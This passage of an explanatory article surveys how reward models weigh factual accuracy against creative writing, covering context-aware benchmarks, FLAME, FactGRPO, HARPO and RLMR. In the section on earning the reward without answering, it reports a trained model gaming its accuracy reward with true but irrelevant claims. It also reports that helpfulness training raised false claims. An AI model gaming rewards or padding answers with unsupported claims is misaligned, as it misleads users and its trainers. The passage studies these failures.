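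Part of the problem was the order of presentation. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. On 62% of the pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the response in the same position both times, so it was right once and wrong once. Assuming it declared no ties, its overall score of 58.4% implies that it was right on about 72% of the other pairs. Kimi-K2.6 was inconsistent on only 10.6% of the pairs, and the same calculation gives about 57%. Some judges may therefore be better at identifying good writing than their average scores suggest, but others are consistent and still often wrong.

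Each pair in WritingPreferenceBench has only one prompt, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a scorer reverses its choice when the prompt changes. It shows only that a scorer may do well when there are errors to detect and badly when the standard is originality or style. But only four annotators judged the English texts, and since readers often disagree about fiction, a different four might have chosen other winners.

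### Four responses, each best once

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) again changes the context, and raises the number of responses to four. Each of its 1,097 items starts with an ordinary request. Language models write four responses to it in different styles, defined by five levels on each of five scales (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure). Another model then reads the four responses and writes a new prompt for each, designed to make that response the best of the four. Two paraphrases of each new prompt bring the total to 12 prompts per item.

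One item concerns the meaning of "armed robbery". Its responses include a terse legal definition and a long, casual explanation. The definition answers a prompt from someone preparing documents for a criminal case, and the explanation answers one from someone who has to explain the crime to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

A scorer that ignores the prompt will pick the best of four responses 25% of the time, because each response is the right answer equally often. On pairs, it will be correct in six comparisons out of 12, or 50%. Its highest-scoring response outscores all three others when it is the right answer, its second outscores two, its third outscores one and its last outscores none.

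Zhou and Li tested 24 set-ups, made up of eight scalar reward models, 14 ways of using language models as scorers and two models trained with DPO. The next table gives some of the results, with a scorer that ignores the prompt for comparison:

| Scorer | Pairs | Best of four | Same order after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
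| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each separately | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |

The best results, 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on the best of four, come from different scorers. If the errors on pairs were independent, a scorer that was right 70% of the time would pick the correct response over all three rivals in about 34% of cases (0.7³). The actual figure is 49%, so the errors cluster, with the scorer clearly identifying the right style on some prompts and missing it altogether on others.

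Paraphrasing the prompt often changed the ranking even though the purpose stayed the same. The Skywork model kept the same ranking across all three versions in 58% of cases, and Qwen3-235B did so in only 16%. Stability alone doesn't make a judge good, since one that ignored the prompt would be perfectly stable. But a judge whose rankings depend more on a request's wording than on its purpose would give the policy an erratic reward.

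A scorer can do badly on this test without preferring the wrong style. A language model that rates each response from 1 to 10 often gives two responses the same rating, and Zhou and Li count a tie as an error. One such scorer got 30% of the pairs right, probably because of ties. RM-Mistral-7B got 50.01% of pairs right, although it had reached about 75% on the scenarios of Pitis and colleagues. It also seems to have kept the same order across paraphrases in fewer than 1% of cases. A scorer that ignored the prompt would always keep the same order, so a technical fault is a more likely explanation than a failure to use the context.

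The highest achievable score is also unclear, because some prompts may fit more than one response. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the items by hand but don't report how often people chose the intended response. They relied mainly on language models to vet the items. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the two main reviewers, was told which response each prompt was supposed to favour. When it judged the responses without that information, it ranked the intended one first in fewer than half the cases.

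### When the score moves but the choice doesn't

Reward models' scores depend on the prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced the prompts with unrelated ones, the scores for the same responses fell. But detecting an off-topic answer is easier than deciding which of two relevant answers better suits a particular audience, such as a lawyer or a group of teenagers.

One way to understand the failures is to split a score into two parts, r(x, y) = g(y) + h(x, y). Here g is the scorer's general liking for a response whatever the prompt, and h is the adjustment for this particular prompt. The gap between two responses a and b is then

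r(x, a) − r(x, b) = [g(a) − g(b)] + [h(x, a) − h(x, b)]

Suppose a scorer gives a technical answer 2 points more than a plain one, before any effect of context. The lawyer's prompt widens this gap by 1.5 points, and the teenagers' prompt narrows it by 1.5. The gaps are then 3.5 and 0.5, so the technical answer wins both times. The gap differs by 3 points between the two prompts, but the scorer gets only half the comparisons right, the same as it would without the context. A policy trained on these scores would learn to give teenagers the legal definition.

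Some features give a response a general advantage with reward models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more like a list or fuller of jargon, then compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with the majority choice of three people. The choices conflicted in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, conflicts were most frequent on jargon and vagueness, at more than 50%.

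Reward models seem to favour such features more strongly than the annotators who labelled their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had it. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Training on extra pairs in which the exaggerated response loses reduced the conflict with people to 32.5%.

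Bharadwaj and colleagues studied reward models trained on the Skywork dataset, including one built on Llama-3.1-8B. RMGAP includes a Skywork model with the same base, which got 64.7% of pairs right. If that model scores jargon higher regardless of the task, it would be worse at choosing the plain explanation for teenagers, which would account for some of its errors. Neither study tested this link.

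Context can also influence a reward model for the wrong reason. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models whose prompts include a user's past choices, each shown as two responses with a label marking the one the user preferred. When they swapped the labels, so that the examples described a user with the opposite taste, only about 14% of the previously correct predictions changed.

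Some predictions should stay the same after the swap, because some answers are better for almost everyone. Still, 14% is a very low rate of change for a model that is supposed to adapt to the user. The models did use the examples, since adding them raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48.4% to 97.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as what the user had previously asked about, without connecting each label to the right response.

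Turning the choices into a description may help. In an experiment with five invented user profiles, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 write a profile from 32 of a user's choices and gave it to their context-aware model. The model's average accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 80.3% with the true profile and 52.8% with none. Wang and colleagues used different data and models, so the comparison with their work is only suggestive. But it fits the result on RPR, where scorers performed better with an explicit criterion than with a situation that required interpretation.

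### Invention against accuracy

None of these datasets includes the choice between the Yemen reply and the Kaldi reply under two different prompts. RPR comes closest, since its list of 40 kinds of criteria includes both "Factual Accuracy" and "Creativity and Originality". But Pitis and colleagues removed prompts with a correct answer, and they told GPT-4 Turbo to choose unrelated criteria instead of direct opposites. They also told it to write two responses that reasonable people would both consider good, which would rule out a legend presented as history.

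The other two datasets also exclude the conflict. Ying and colleagues filtered out factual inconsistencies so that only the quality of the writing would matter. Zhou and Li varied the style and checked that answers to mathematics and coding problems remained correct. A scorer could get a perfect score on either dataset without having to reward a falsehood in a story and penalise the same falsehood in a history.

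A direct test would need only the two replies about coffee, the two prompts, and many similar sets on other subjects. Reward models might do better on it than on RPR, because "Tell me a bedtime story" signals the task more clearly than a paragraph about a student's coursework. But they might do worse, because their training data probably contain few comparisons in which a false account is preferred to a true one.

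Some evidence covers only the factual side. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports results on ContextualJudgeBench, where a good response has to rely on a supplied text. Most of the open-weight models and specialised reward models scored only slightly above chance overall. They often ranked a response that attempted an answer above one that declined, even when the text didn't contain enough information to answer. Further training on suitable comparisons improved results in most categories. Without that training, a scorer with this bias would reward a model for making something up when it should have declined to answer.

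## What happens when factual accuracy is rewarded only on factual requests?

A developer can sort requests first and reward accuracy only on the factual ones, rather than rely on one reward model to distinguish between tasks. Lin and colleagues published the first clear test of this idea in 2024. Their method, FLAME (factuality-aware alignment), made a model's answers more accurate with no apparent loss of helpfulness. When an independent team retrained the models in 2026, accuracy improved again, but helpfulness fell.

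### Counting supported claims

Lin and colleagues measured accuracy with FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined it as the share of a response's claims that a chosen source supports. A person or a program breaks the response into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each one against the source:

FActScore(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

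A response's score is the share of its atomic facts that the source supports, and a model's score is the average over the responses in which it gave an answer. Suppose a history of coffee contains five atomic facts: Sufis drank coffee, they lived in Yemen, they drank it in the fifteenth century, a goatherd called Kaldi discovered it, and the discovery happened around 850. If the source supports only the three about the Sufis, the response scores 60%. Removing the two facts about Kaldi's discovery would raise the score to 100%, but so would removing everything except the fact that the Sufis lived in Yemen, because the measure doesn't penalize omissions. The measure makes sense only for factual tasks, not for stories.

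Min and colleagues applied the measure to biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. Lin and colleagues used the same people for their main test of accuracy.

### Why training for helpfulness added false claims

The baseline in the FLAME study was ordinary training in two stages. Lin and colleagues first trained Llama-2 70B, a language model from Meta, to imitate 3,200 human-written responses from Open Assistant. The resulting model then wrote four responses to each of about 20,000 further requests and graded them itself from 1 to 5. The highest-graded and lowest-graded responses to each request formed a preference pair for the second stage, DPO.

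The grading instructions gave points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, organisation and expertise. No points depended on whether a claim was true, and the model had no documents to check claims against. Training on these pairs made responses to general requests 64% longer. In biographies, the average number of correct claims rose from 21.1 to 24.6, while false claims rose from 26.8 to 35.0. About 70% of the additional claims were false, compared with 56% of the claims before training.

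This fits an earlier result from Min and colleagues, who found that claims towards the end of a response are less accurate. They suggest that models start with common knowledge, such as a person's nationality and profession, then move on to details that appeared less often in their training text. Early mistakes also lead to later ones. A reward for detail therefore pushes a model towards these rarer details, which it is more likely to get wrong.

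The share of supported claims didn't fall on every test. On Alpaca Fact, a set of 241 factual requests, it rose from 38.6% to 41.6%, because correct facts increased faster than false ones. But the number of false facts went up on all three tests.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, 2025) saw a similar effect in a different model, Qwen3-8B. After they trained it with a reward from a language model that judged overall quality, the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one of their examples, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

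### How FLAME treats each kind of request

In FLAME, the model first classifies each request by whether an answer needs "factual knowledge from Wikipedia". It classed 1,013 of the 3,200 Open Assistant requests as fact-based, including the history of coffee, and the other 2,187 as not fact-based, including the pig story. Some of these classifications are odd. For example, it classed "Can you tell me a bit about what has gone into your creation?" as not fact-based, although a false answer would mislead the person who asked.

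In the supervised stage, the model still learns from human-written responses to requests that aren't fact-based. For fact-based requests, it learns from responses that the original Llama-2 wrote when prompted with five examples. People can look up facts, but a pilot experiment had shown that training on accurate text can make a model less accurate. When Lin and colleagues gave a smaller model, Llama-2 7B, relevant documents, the FActScore of its biographies rose from 39.1 to 55.4. But a copy trained to imitate those biographies without the documents scored 35.7, lower than a copy trained on the model's unaided biographies (37.9). When they used DPO to make the model prefer the document-based biographies, the score fell to 23.5. Lin and colleagues think that training on unfamiliar facts encourages a model to state things it hasn't learned.

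In the preference stage, every request still supplies pairs chosen for helpfulness. Fact-based requests, such as one for a history of coffee, also supply pairs chosen for accuracy, in which the preferred response has the highest share of supported claims and the rejected one has the lowest. A request for a pig story supplies no accuracy pairs, so it affects training only through the helpfulness reward. Lin and colleagues discarded an accuracy pair if the helpfulness grades of its two responses differed by more than half a point.

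The accuracy scorer was fairly crude. It split a response into claims, retrieved ten passages from Wikipedia, and had a small language model check each claim against them. When the scorer ranked responses by their number of errors, the correlation with human rankings was only 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### Helpfulness, accuracy or both

Lin and colleagues measured helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a test with 805 varied requests. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's response with that of the model trained on helpfulness alone, so that model's win rate is 50% by definition.

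| Preference training | Win rate | FActScore on biographies | Correct facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Accuracy only | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Both | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Both, after FLAME's supervised stage | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Training on accuracy alone gave the model a better FActScore than training on helpfulness alone, but a much lower win rate. Using both rewards kept the gain in helpfulness, but the resulting FActScore of 44.9 was almost the same as the 44.7 before any preference training. The accuracy pairs therefore only offset the accuracy lost through helpfulness training. The full method scored higher because of its supervised stage, which had reached 49.5 by itself.

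### Rewarding accuracy on every request

To find out whether the sorting mattered, Lin and colleagues also trained a version without it, in which every request supplied accuracy pairs. Another version sorted individual sentences as well as requests:

| Where accuracy counted | Win rate | FActScore | Correct facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 46.8% | 46.8 | 21.7 | 25.3 |
| Factual requests | 51.7% | 45.0 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
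| Factual sentences within factual requests | 51.3% | 42.9 | 25.5 | 36.8 |

Rewarding accuracy on all requests made the biographies slightly more accurate but reduced the win rate by 4.9 points. Only about 30% of the AlpacaEval requests are fact-based, so most of the win rate depends on requests where FLAME adds no accuracy reward. This comparison is the study's best evidence for rewarding accuracy only on fact-based requests.

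The result isn't conclusive, because chance alone can move a win rate on 805 requests by about 3.5 points in either direction, and Lin and colleagues report only one result for each version. The supervised stage gives some support, since sorting there raised both the win rate against the ordinary supervised model, from 47.6% to 51.2%, and FActScore, from 48.4 to 49.5.

Accuracy fell when a model sorted sentences into factual and non-factual so that only the factual ones were checked. False facts per biography rose to 36.8, more than after training on helpfulness alone. Sorting was a reasonable idea, since some sentences need no checking, such as "Of course" at the start of an answer about an old computer. Lin and colleagues think the model sorted the sentences too inaccurately, which added noise to the reward. In one of their examples, it classed the last line of a worked cubic equation as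 factual knowledge from Wikipedia. Classing a factual sentence as non-factual may do more harm, because a false claim in it would not lower the response's reward.

*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) had more success with sentence-level feedback. It used questions that asked for information and marked a sentence as good only if the evidence supported every claim in it, without first separating sentences that needed checking from those that didn't. Removing this feedback lowered the combined score for accuracy and detail from 77.1 to 73.1. Sentence-level feedback can therefore help, and the sorting was probably the weak point in FLAME's version. *FACTALIGN* also needed ordinary preference data. Without it, the score fell to 61.3, about where it had been before training, and the model often repeated itself.

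### When accuracy alone is not enough for a factual request

Sorting whole requests can be unreliable too. For *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), three of whom had worked on FLAME, tried to use a language model to find fact-seeking questions in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The results were so noisy that the team generated 7,000 artificial questions instead.

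Even on factual questions, a reward for accuracy alone made the answers less helpful. It raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judging model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was said he was an immigration attorney, then listed facts about immigration law. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added a reward for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's, the new answers were preferred 54.4% of the time, and 68.1% of claims were still supported.

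Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced the problem by giving no partial credit. GPT-4.1 picked out requests whose answers contained checkable facts. Each response to these requests earned 1 if the retrieved documents contradicted nothing in it, and 0 otherwise. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, while the AlpacaEval score fell only from 54.7 to 53.9. A graded reward for the share of supported claims cut the AlpacaEval score to 42.2. In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones only from 8.8 to 8.6. How developers reward accuracy can therefore matter as much as which requests they reward it on.

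### The 2026 reproduction

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained FLAME and its baselines at the original size, with 70 billion parameters:

| Model | Win rate, published | Win rate, reproduced | FActScore, published | FActScore, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised stage | 27.1% | 26.1% | 44.7 | 53.9 |
| Ordinary supervised stage and helpfulness pairs | 50.0% | 50.0% | 42.3 | 51.6 |
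| FLAME's supervised stage | 29.1% | 19.3% | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Full FLAME | 51.2% | 37.7% | 47.9 | 54.2 |

FLAME's FActScore was 54.2 in the reproduction, up from the published 47.9, but the ordinary models' scores rose more, by about nine points. This reduced FLAME's advantage over ordinary training from the published 5.6 points to 2.6. FLAME had a similar advantage on Alpaca Fact but none on FAVA, a third set of factual requests.

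The fall in the win rate from 51.2% to 37.7% is far too large to be explained by which requests happened to be in the test. It could still be due to differences in the training or the judge. Lin and colleagues hadn't released their code or reward models, so Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the method from the published description. They used substitutes for both reward models and a different system for finding evidence on open-ended requests. Their judge was a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo, because OpenAI had retired the old one. They also left out 1,630 examples of how to grade responses, which Lin and colleagues had mixed into FLAME's supervised training.

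Before any preference training, the model from FLAME's supervised stage already had a lower win rate than the one from the ordinary supervised stage (19.3% against 26.1%), so the accuracy pairs can't explain all of the loss. Amatya and colleagues trained each model once and say they can't isolate the cause.

Amatya and colleagues' reproduction supports a weaker form of the claim about accuracy. Ordinary preference training lowered the FActScore by 2.3 points, while FLAME's version lowered it by only 0.4. The claim that FLAME's version doesn't reduce helpfulness is now doubtful. The reproduction didn't retrain the version that rewarded accuracy on all requests, so its results neither confirm nor refute the benefit of limiting that reward to factual requests.

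### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues then compared FLAME with four other factuality methods, including FACTALIGN and FactGRPO, their name for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. They applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot model, and tested the resulting models on two sets of short questions and two sets of requests for longer answers. No method significantly beat the original model overall. With FLAME, 33.8% of the claims in biographies were supported, compared with 35.1% for the original model. On Alpaca Fact, the figures were 62.1% and 61.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

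There were two exceptions on biographies after the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims. A method called FAITH had a higher share of supported claims, but only because its answers contained fewer than one claim on average. FactGRPO gained 0.017 on a 0-to-1 measure that combines accuracy and detail.

This comparison is weaker evidence against FLAME than it may seem. Lin and colleagues designed FLAME to replace ordinary preference training and compared it with a model that had received that training. Amatya and colleagues applied it to a chatbot that had already received such training. FLAME also requires a model to learn from its own knowledge, but they reused responses from the larger Llama-2 model to train the smaller one. FactGRPO was at a disadvantage too, because it received only about a tenth of the training described in its paper.

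### Earning the reward without answering the question

The reproduction also found that a model can earn a high accuracy reward for a useless answer. One model trained with FactGRPO was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It wrote that it had no information about Suarez, then that garden designers consider climate and soil type. The accuracy part of its reward was 0.93 out of 1. Its training left out the relevance reward. Amatya and colleagues trained another model with the full reward, but relevance could add at most 0.1, and the total still tended to rise with the number of true but irrelevant claims. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such claims.

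Common measures of accuracy have the same weakness. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims from methods that gave long answers, the share of claims that were supported fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca Fact. Those figures are upper limits, because a human check confirmed only 55% of the filter's decisions to remove a claim.

FAITH failed differently. Its supervised training on short reference answers to quiz-like questions cut the average biography from 274 words to three. Quiz answers and biographies are both factual, so simply dividing requests into factual and creative wouldn't have prevented this.

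### What happened to the stories?

Lin and colleagues didn't score creative writing separately, so the effect of FLAME on the pig story is unknown. Adding accuracy pairs to ordinary preference training shortened responses by 4% to 8% on the three factual tests but left the average length on AlpacaEval almost unchanged. This is weak evidence that the accuracy reward mainly affected factual requests, as intended. But caution learned from histories could still carry over into stories.

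*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) measured divergent creativity, the ability to produce many different ideas, before and after applying several methods for reducing hallucination. It reports that some methods increased divergent creativity and others reduced it. A model that invents less on factual requests could therefore become either more or less imaginative on creative ones.

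## Can one reward model score both faithfulness and imagination?

FLAME left open how an accuracy reward affects stories. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei trained a single generative reward model both to find unsupported claims and to judge writing, then used it to train five small language models. All five became more faithful to their sources and scored higher on creative writing. But the reward model made the two judgements separately, and a hand-written rule combined them.

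A response is faithful here if the text supplied with the request supports everything the response says. Anything unsupported counts as a hallucination. A faithful response can still be false. For example, a faithful summary of an article that wrongly credits Kaldi with discovering coffee will repeat the error.

### One scorer with two jobs

The scorer started as Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. To judge faithfulness, it reads a source and one response, decides whether the response contains anything unsupported, and marks any unsupported passages. To judge writing, it reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The faithfulness examples came from RAGTruth, a collection in which people had marked the unsupported passages. The writing examples came from Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark for comparing chatbots.

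Yu and colleagues trained the scorer by reinforcement learning. A verdict in the required format earned one point, and a correct writing verdict earned another. A correct faithfulness verdict earned up to one extra point, depending on how well the marked passages matched the human ones. To find out whether the jobs interfered, they compared scorers trained with and without the writing examples:

| Scorer | Detecting unfaithful responses (F1) | Choosing the preferred response |
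|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 74.58% | 57.22% |
| Trained on faithfulness | 78.41% | 57.31% |
| Trained on faithfulness and writing | 78.08% | 59.91% |

F1 combines precision, the share of responses flagged as unfaithful that really are, with recall, the share of unfaithful responses the scorer catches. Adding the writing examples improved the scorer's choice of responses by 2.6 points on Auto-J, a preference test, and lowered its detection F1 by a third of a point, a drop that could easily be chance. Auto-J covers requests in general, so the improvement isn't specific to creative writing.

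The jobs probably interfered so little because their inputs always looked different. The scorer received a source and one response for one job and a pair of responses for the other, so the input format showed which standard applied. The scorer also never had to weigh good writing against an invented fact.

### The gate and the schedule

A formula determines that decision during policy training. In the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several responses to the same prompt. Training then makes responses with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

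The faithfulness reward is 1 if the scorer marks nothing. Otherwise it is negative, and its size is the share of the text that the scorer marked. The writing reward comes from comparing the response with a reference answer. A gate then combines the two:

reward = faithfulness reward + writing reward, if the scorer marks nothing

reward = faithfulness reward, if it marks anything

The usual alternative is to average the two rewards. Suppose the policy writes three summaries of an article about coffee in Yemen, and the writing reward runs from 0 to 1:

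| Summary | Writing | Faithfulness | Average | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively and faithful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dull and faithful | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lively, with a tenth of it invented | 1 | −0.1 | 0.45 | −0.1 |

Under the average, the partly invented summary scores almost as well as the dull one. Both fall below the group's mean of 0.65, so training discourages them about equally. Under the gate, the mean is 0.97, with the dull summary just above it and the partly invented one far below.

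Yu and colleagues also changed the mix of prompts during training. At step t of T, the share of creative-writing prompts was

share = 0.9 cos( πt / 2T ) + 0.05

The share of creative prompts starts at 95%, is still 69% halfway through, and ends at 5%. This schedule was meant to begin with what the model already does well and move gradually to factual tasks, keeping a few creative prompts to preserve its writing ability.

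### Results on Qwen3-4B

Yu and colleagues tested the finished policies on 831 summaries and 2,556 answers to questions about supplied documents. The hallucination rates below are the percentages of these outputs in which the scorer marked a hallucination. The creative scores come from 250 creative prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0, and the general scores come from 500 difficult prompts in the same benchmark. Higher is better for both scores.

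| Training of Qwen3-4B | Hallucination rate, summaries | Hallucination rate, answers | Creative score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Accuracy reward only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Fixed average of both | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Each reward did damage when used alone. The accuracy reward reduced the number of unfaithful summaries from 61 to 6, but it cut the creative score by more than 40% and the general score by more than half. The model's summaries quickly became short and cautious.

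The writing reward raised the creative score to 43.35, but the number of unfaithful summaries rose to 202. Length may explain part of this, because the summaries kept growing during training and a single unsupported passage makes a whole summary count as unfaithful. If every sentence had a 1% chance of being unsupported, about 8% of eight-sentence summaries and about 25% of 28-sentence summaries would contain an error. The hallucination rate for answers to questions, by contrast, fell slightly with the writing reward.

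The fixed average narrowly beat HARPO on two of the four measures. It produced 23 unfaithful answers, compared with HARPO's 26, and its creative score was 1.3 points higher on only 250 prompts. HARPO did better on the other two measures by wider margins, with 9 unfaithful summaries against 31 and more than twice the general score. HARPO therefore looks like the better compromise for this model, though Yu and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

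HARPO also improved all four measures on the other models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On Qwen3-8B, the largest, the hallucination rate on summaries fell from 4.93% to 1.56% and the creative score rose from 33.76 to 41.43. Some other gains were tiny, such as the rise in creative score from 2.33 to 2.66 on Qwen2.5-3B. The single-reward and fixed-average comparisons exist only for Qwen3-4B.

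The order of the training data mattered a great deal. When Yu and colleagues reversed the schedule, so that training ended mostly on creative prompts, the creative score reached 34.30, but 9.64% of summaries were unfaithful, a higher rate than before training. With a constant mix of prompts, HARPO did worse than the fixed average on all three measures reported for it: 4.09% of summaries and 1.17% of answers were unfaithful, and the creative score was 23.65.

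That makes it hard to tell how much the gate contributed. The fixed average used the same training data as HARPO, but Yu and colleagues don't specify what schedule it used. If it used a constant mix, HARPO's schedule may have produced the improvement while the gate made things worse. If it used HARPO's schedule, the gate probably caused the drop in unfaithful summaries.

Neither kind of measurement is fully independent of the scorer. The same scorer rewarded the policy for avoiding hallucinations and counted them afterwards. On RAGTruth it caught only 61% of unfaithful summaries, and a policy trained against it may learn to make the kinds of error it misses, so the true hallucination rates could be considerably higher than reported. The creative and general scores come from the same benchmark that supplied the scorer's writing examples.

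### Does the gate apply to stories?

As written, the gate applies to every prompt, including requests for stories, and Yu and colleagues don't explain what source a story has to be faithful to. If the scorer treats the request as the source, "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon" supports the pig and the moon but not a rocket. A story with a rocket would then lose its writing reward for including the kind of detail the user wanted.

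The scorer might instead mark nothing in stories, since its faithfulness training covered only summaries and answers to questions. Every story would then receive the same faithfulness reward of 1, which would have no effect because GRPO compares each response with its group's average, and the gate would stay open. The higher creative scores make it unlikely that the gate closed on most stories, but it may have closed on some. That could be one reason HARPO's creative score was well below the 43.35 from the writing reward alone.

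A policy could also raise its creative score without inventing more, because HARPO's writing reward covers helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and novelty. For example, it could write a tighter story with the same plot. Nobody measured how much the stories departed from fact, and HARPO didn't test requests such as one for the history of coffee, where the model has to answer from its own knowledge.

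FLAME chose its accuracy reward based on the request, whereas HARPO's gate depends on what the scorer finds in the response. To handle both the coffee and pigs examples, the gate would need to account for when invention is allowed, for example by using weights that depend on the prompt.

### Writing well and following the rules

A similar method works for a milder conflict, between writing quality and explicit rules such as word limits. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLMR*, give the example of a slogan for extreme sports equipment that must start with X and have at most 15 words. Their writing scorer gave 8.9 to a 13-word slogan and 9.0 to a 16-word one. A policy trained on those scores alone would learn to favour the slogan that breaks the limit.

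Liao and colleagues used two models. A Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on 200,000 human comparisons of writing, gave each response a writing score. A general language model listed the rules in each request and checked whether the response obeyed all of them. If a response broke any rule, the method subtracted a penalty δ from its writing score, just large enough to put every rule-breaking response below the group's average.

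Suppose k of n responses break a rule, r_max is the highest score among those k, and Σr is the sum of all n scores. After the penalty, the group's average is (Σr − kδ)/n. The best of the rule-breakers must be at least a margin γ below that:

r_max − δ ≤ (Σr − kδ)/n − γ

Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ ( n·r_max + n·γ − Σr ) / (n − k)

For the two slogans, with γ at 0.5, the penalty is (18 + 1 − 17.9)/1 = 1.1. The longer slogan's score drops to 7.9, half a point below the new average of 8.4. If every response in a group breaks a rule, the denominator is zero, and Liao and colleagues discard the group because it has no acceptable response to favour.

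This is gentler than HARPO's gate. A well-written response that breaks a rule can still score higher than a poor one that obeys, although training discourages both. On Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, the results were:

| Reward | WritingBench (quality) | WriteEval (quality) | ComplexBench (instructions) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
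| Writing only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Rules only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Fixed average | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

As in HARPO, training with one reward alone made the model worse at what that reward didn't measure. The writing reward led to much longer responses, averaging more than 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words). But RLMR beat the fixed average on all four measures, which HARPO didn't. It also did so on three other models, except for a drop from 53.91% to 52.35% on ComplexBench for the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. People who compared 200 sets of responses also preferred RLMR to both the writing-only reward and the fixed average.

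The result doesn't transfer directly to fact and fiction. A slogan can be as imaginative in 13 words as in 16, so one response can satisfy both rewards. But a bedtime story in which goats discover coffee violates a rule against unsupported claims, however well the policy writes.

### Do accuracy and creativity inherently trade off?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that they do, and call creativity and factuality "fundamentally at odds". They describe the conflict as

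accuracy + α × creativity = κ

where α is the weight given to creativity and κ is the model's total capacity. More creativity then always means less accuracy, and a model meant to do everything will be worse at both. But this conclusion follows only because the equation assumes a fixed total. Mohsin and colleagues offer it as a natural framework and don't derive it from how language models work.

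HARPO is evidence against a total that stays fixed during training, since all five models improved on both counts. A defender could reply that the original models were using their capacity badly, and that the limit applies only to the best achievable results. The runs on Qwen3-4B give some support to that weaker claim. Leaving out the base model and the constant mix, both of which HARPO beat on every measure reported for them, no run was better than another on both faithful summaries and creative writing:

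| Training of Qwen3-4B | Hallucination rate, summaries | Creative score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | 0.72 | 9.74 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 27.54 |
| Fixed average | 3.73 | 28.83 |
| HARPO with the schedule reversed | 9.64 | 34.30 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31 | 43.35 |

However, the trade-off between creativity and faithfulness varies enormously across these runs, whereas the equation makes it constant. Moving from the accuracy reward to HARPO adds nearly 18 points of creative score and three more unfaithful summaries. Moving from HARPO to the fixed average adds 1.3 points and 22 more unfaithful summaries. The runs also measure faithfulness and creativity on different prompts, and the same model can write a faithful summary for one prompt and an inventive story for another. The losses must therefore come from how training on one task affects the other, and better training might reduce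 them.

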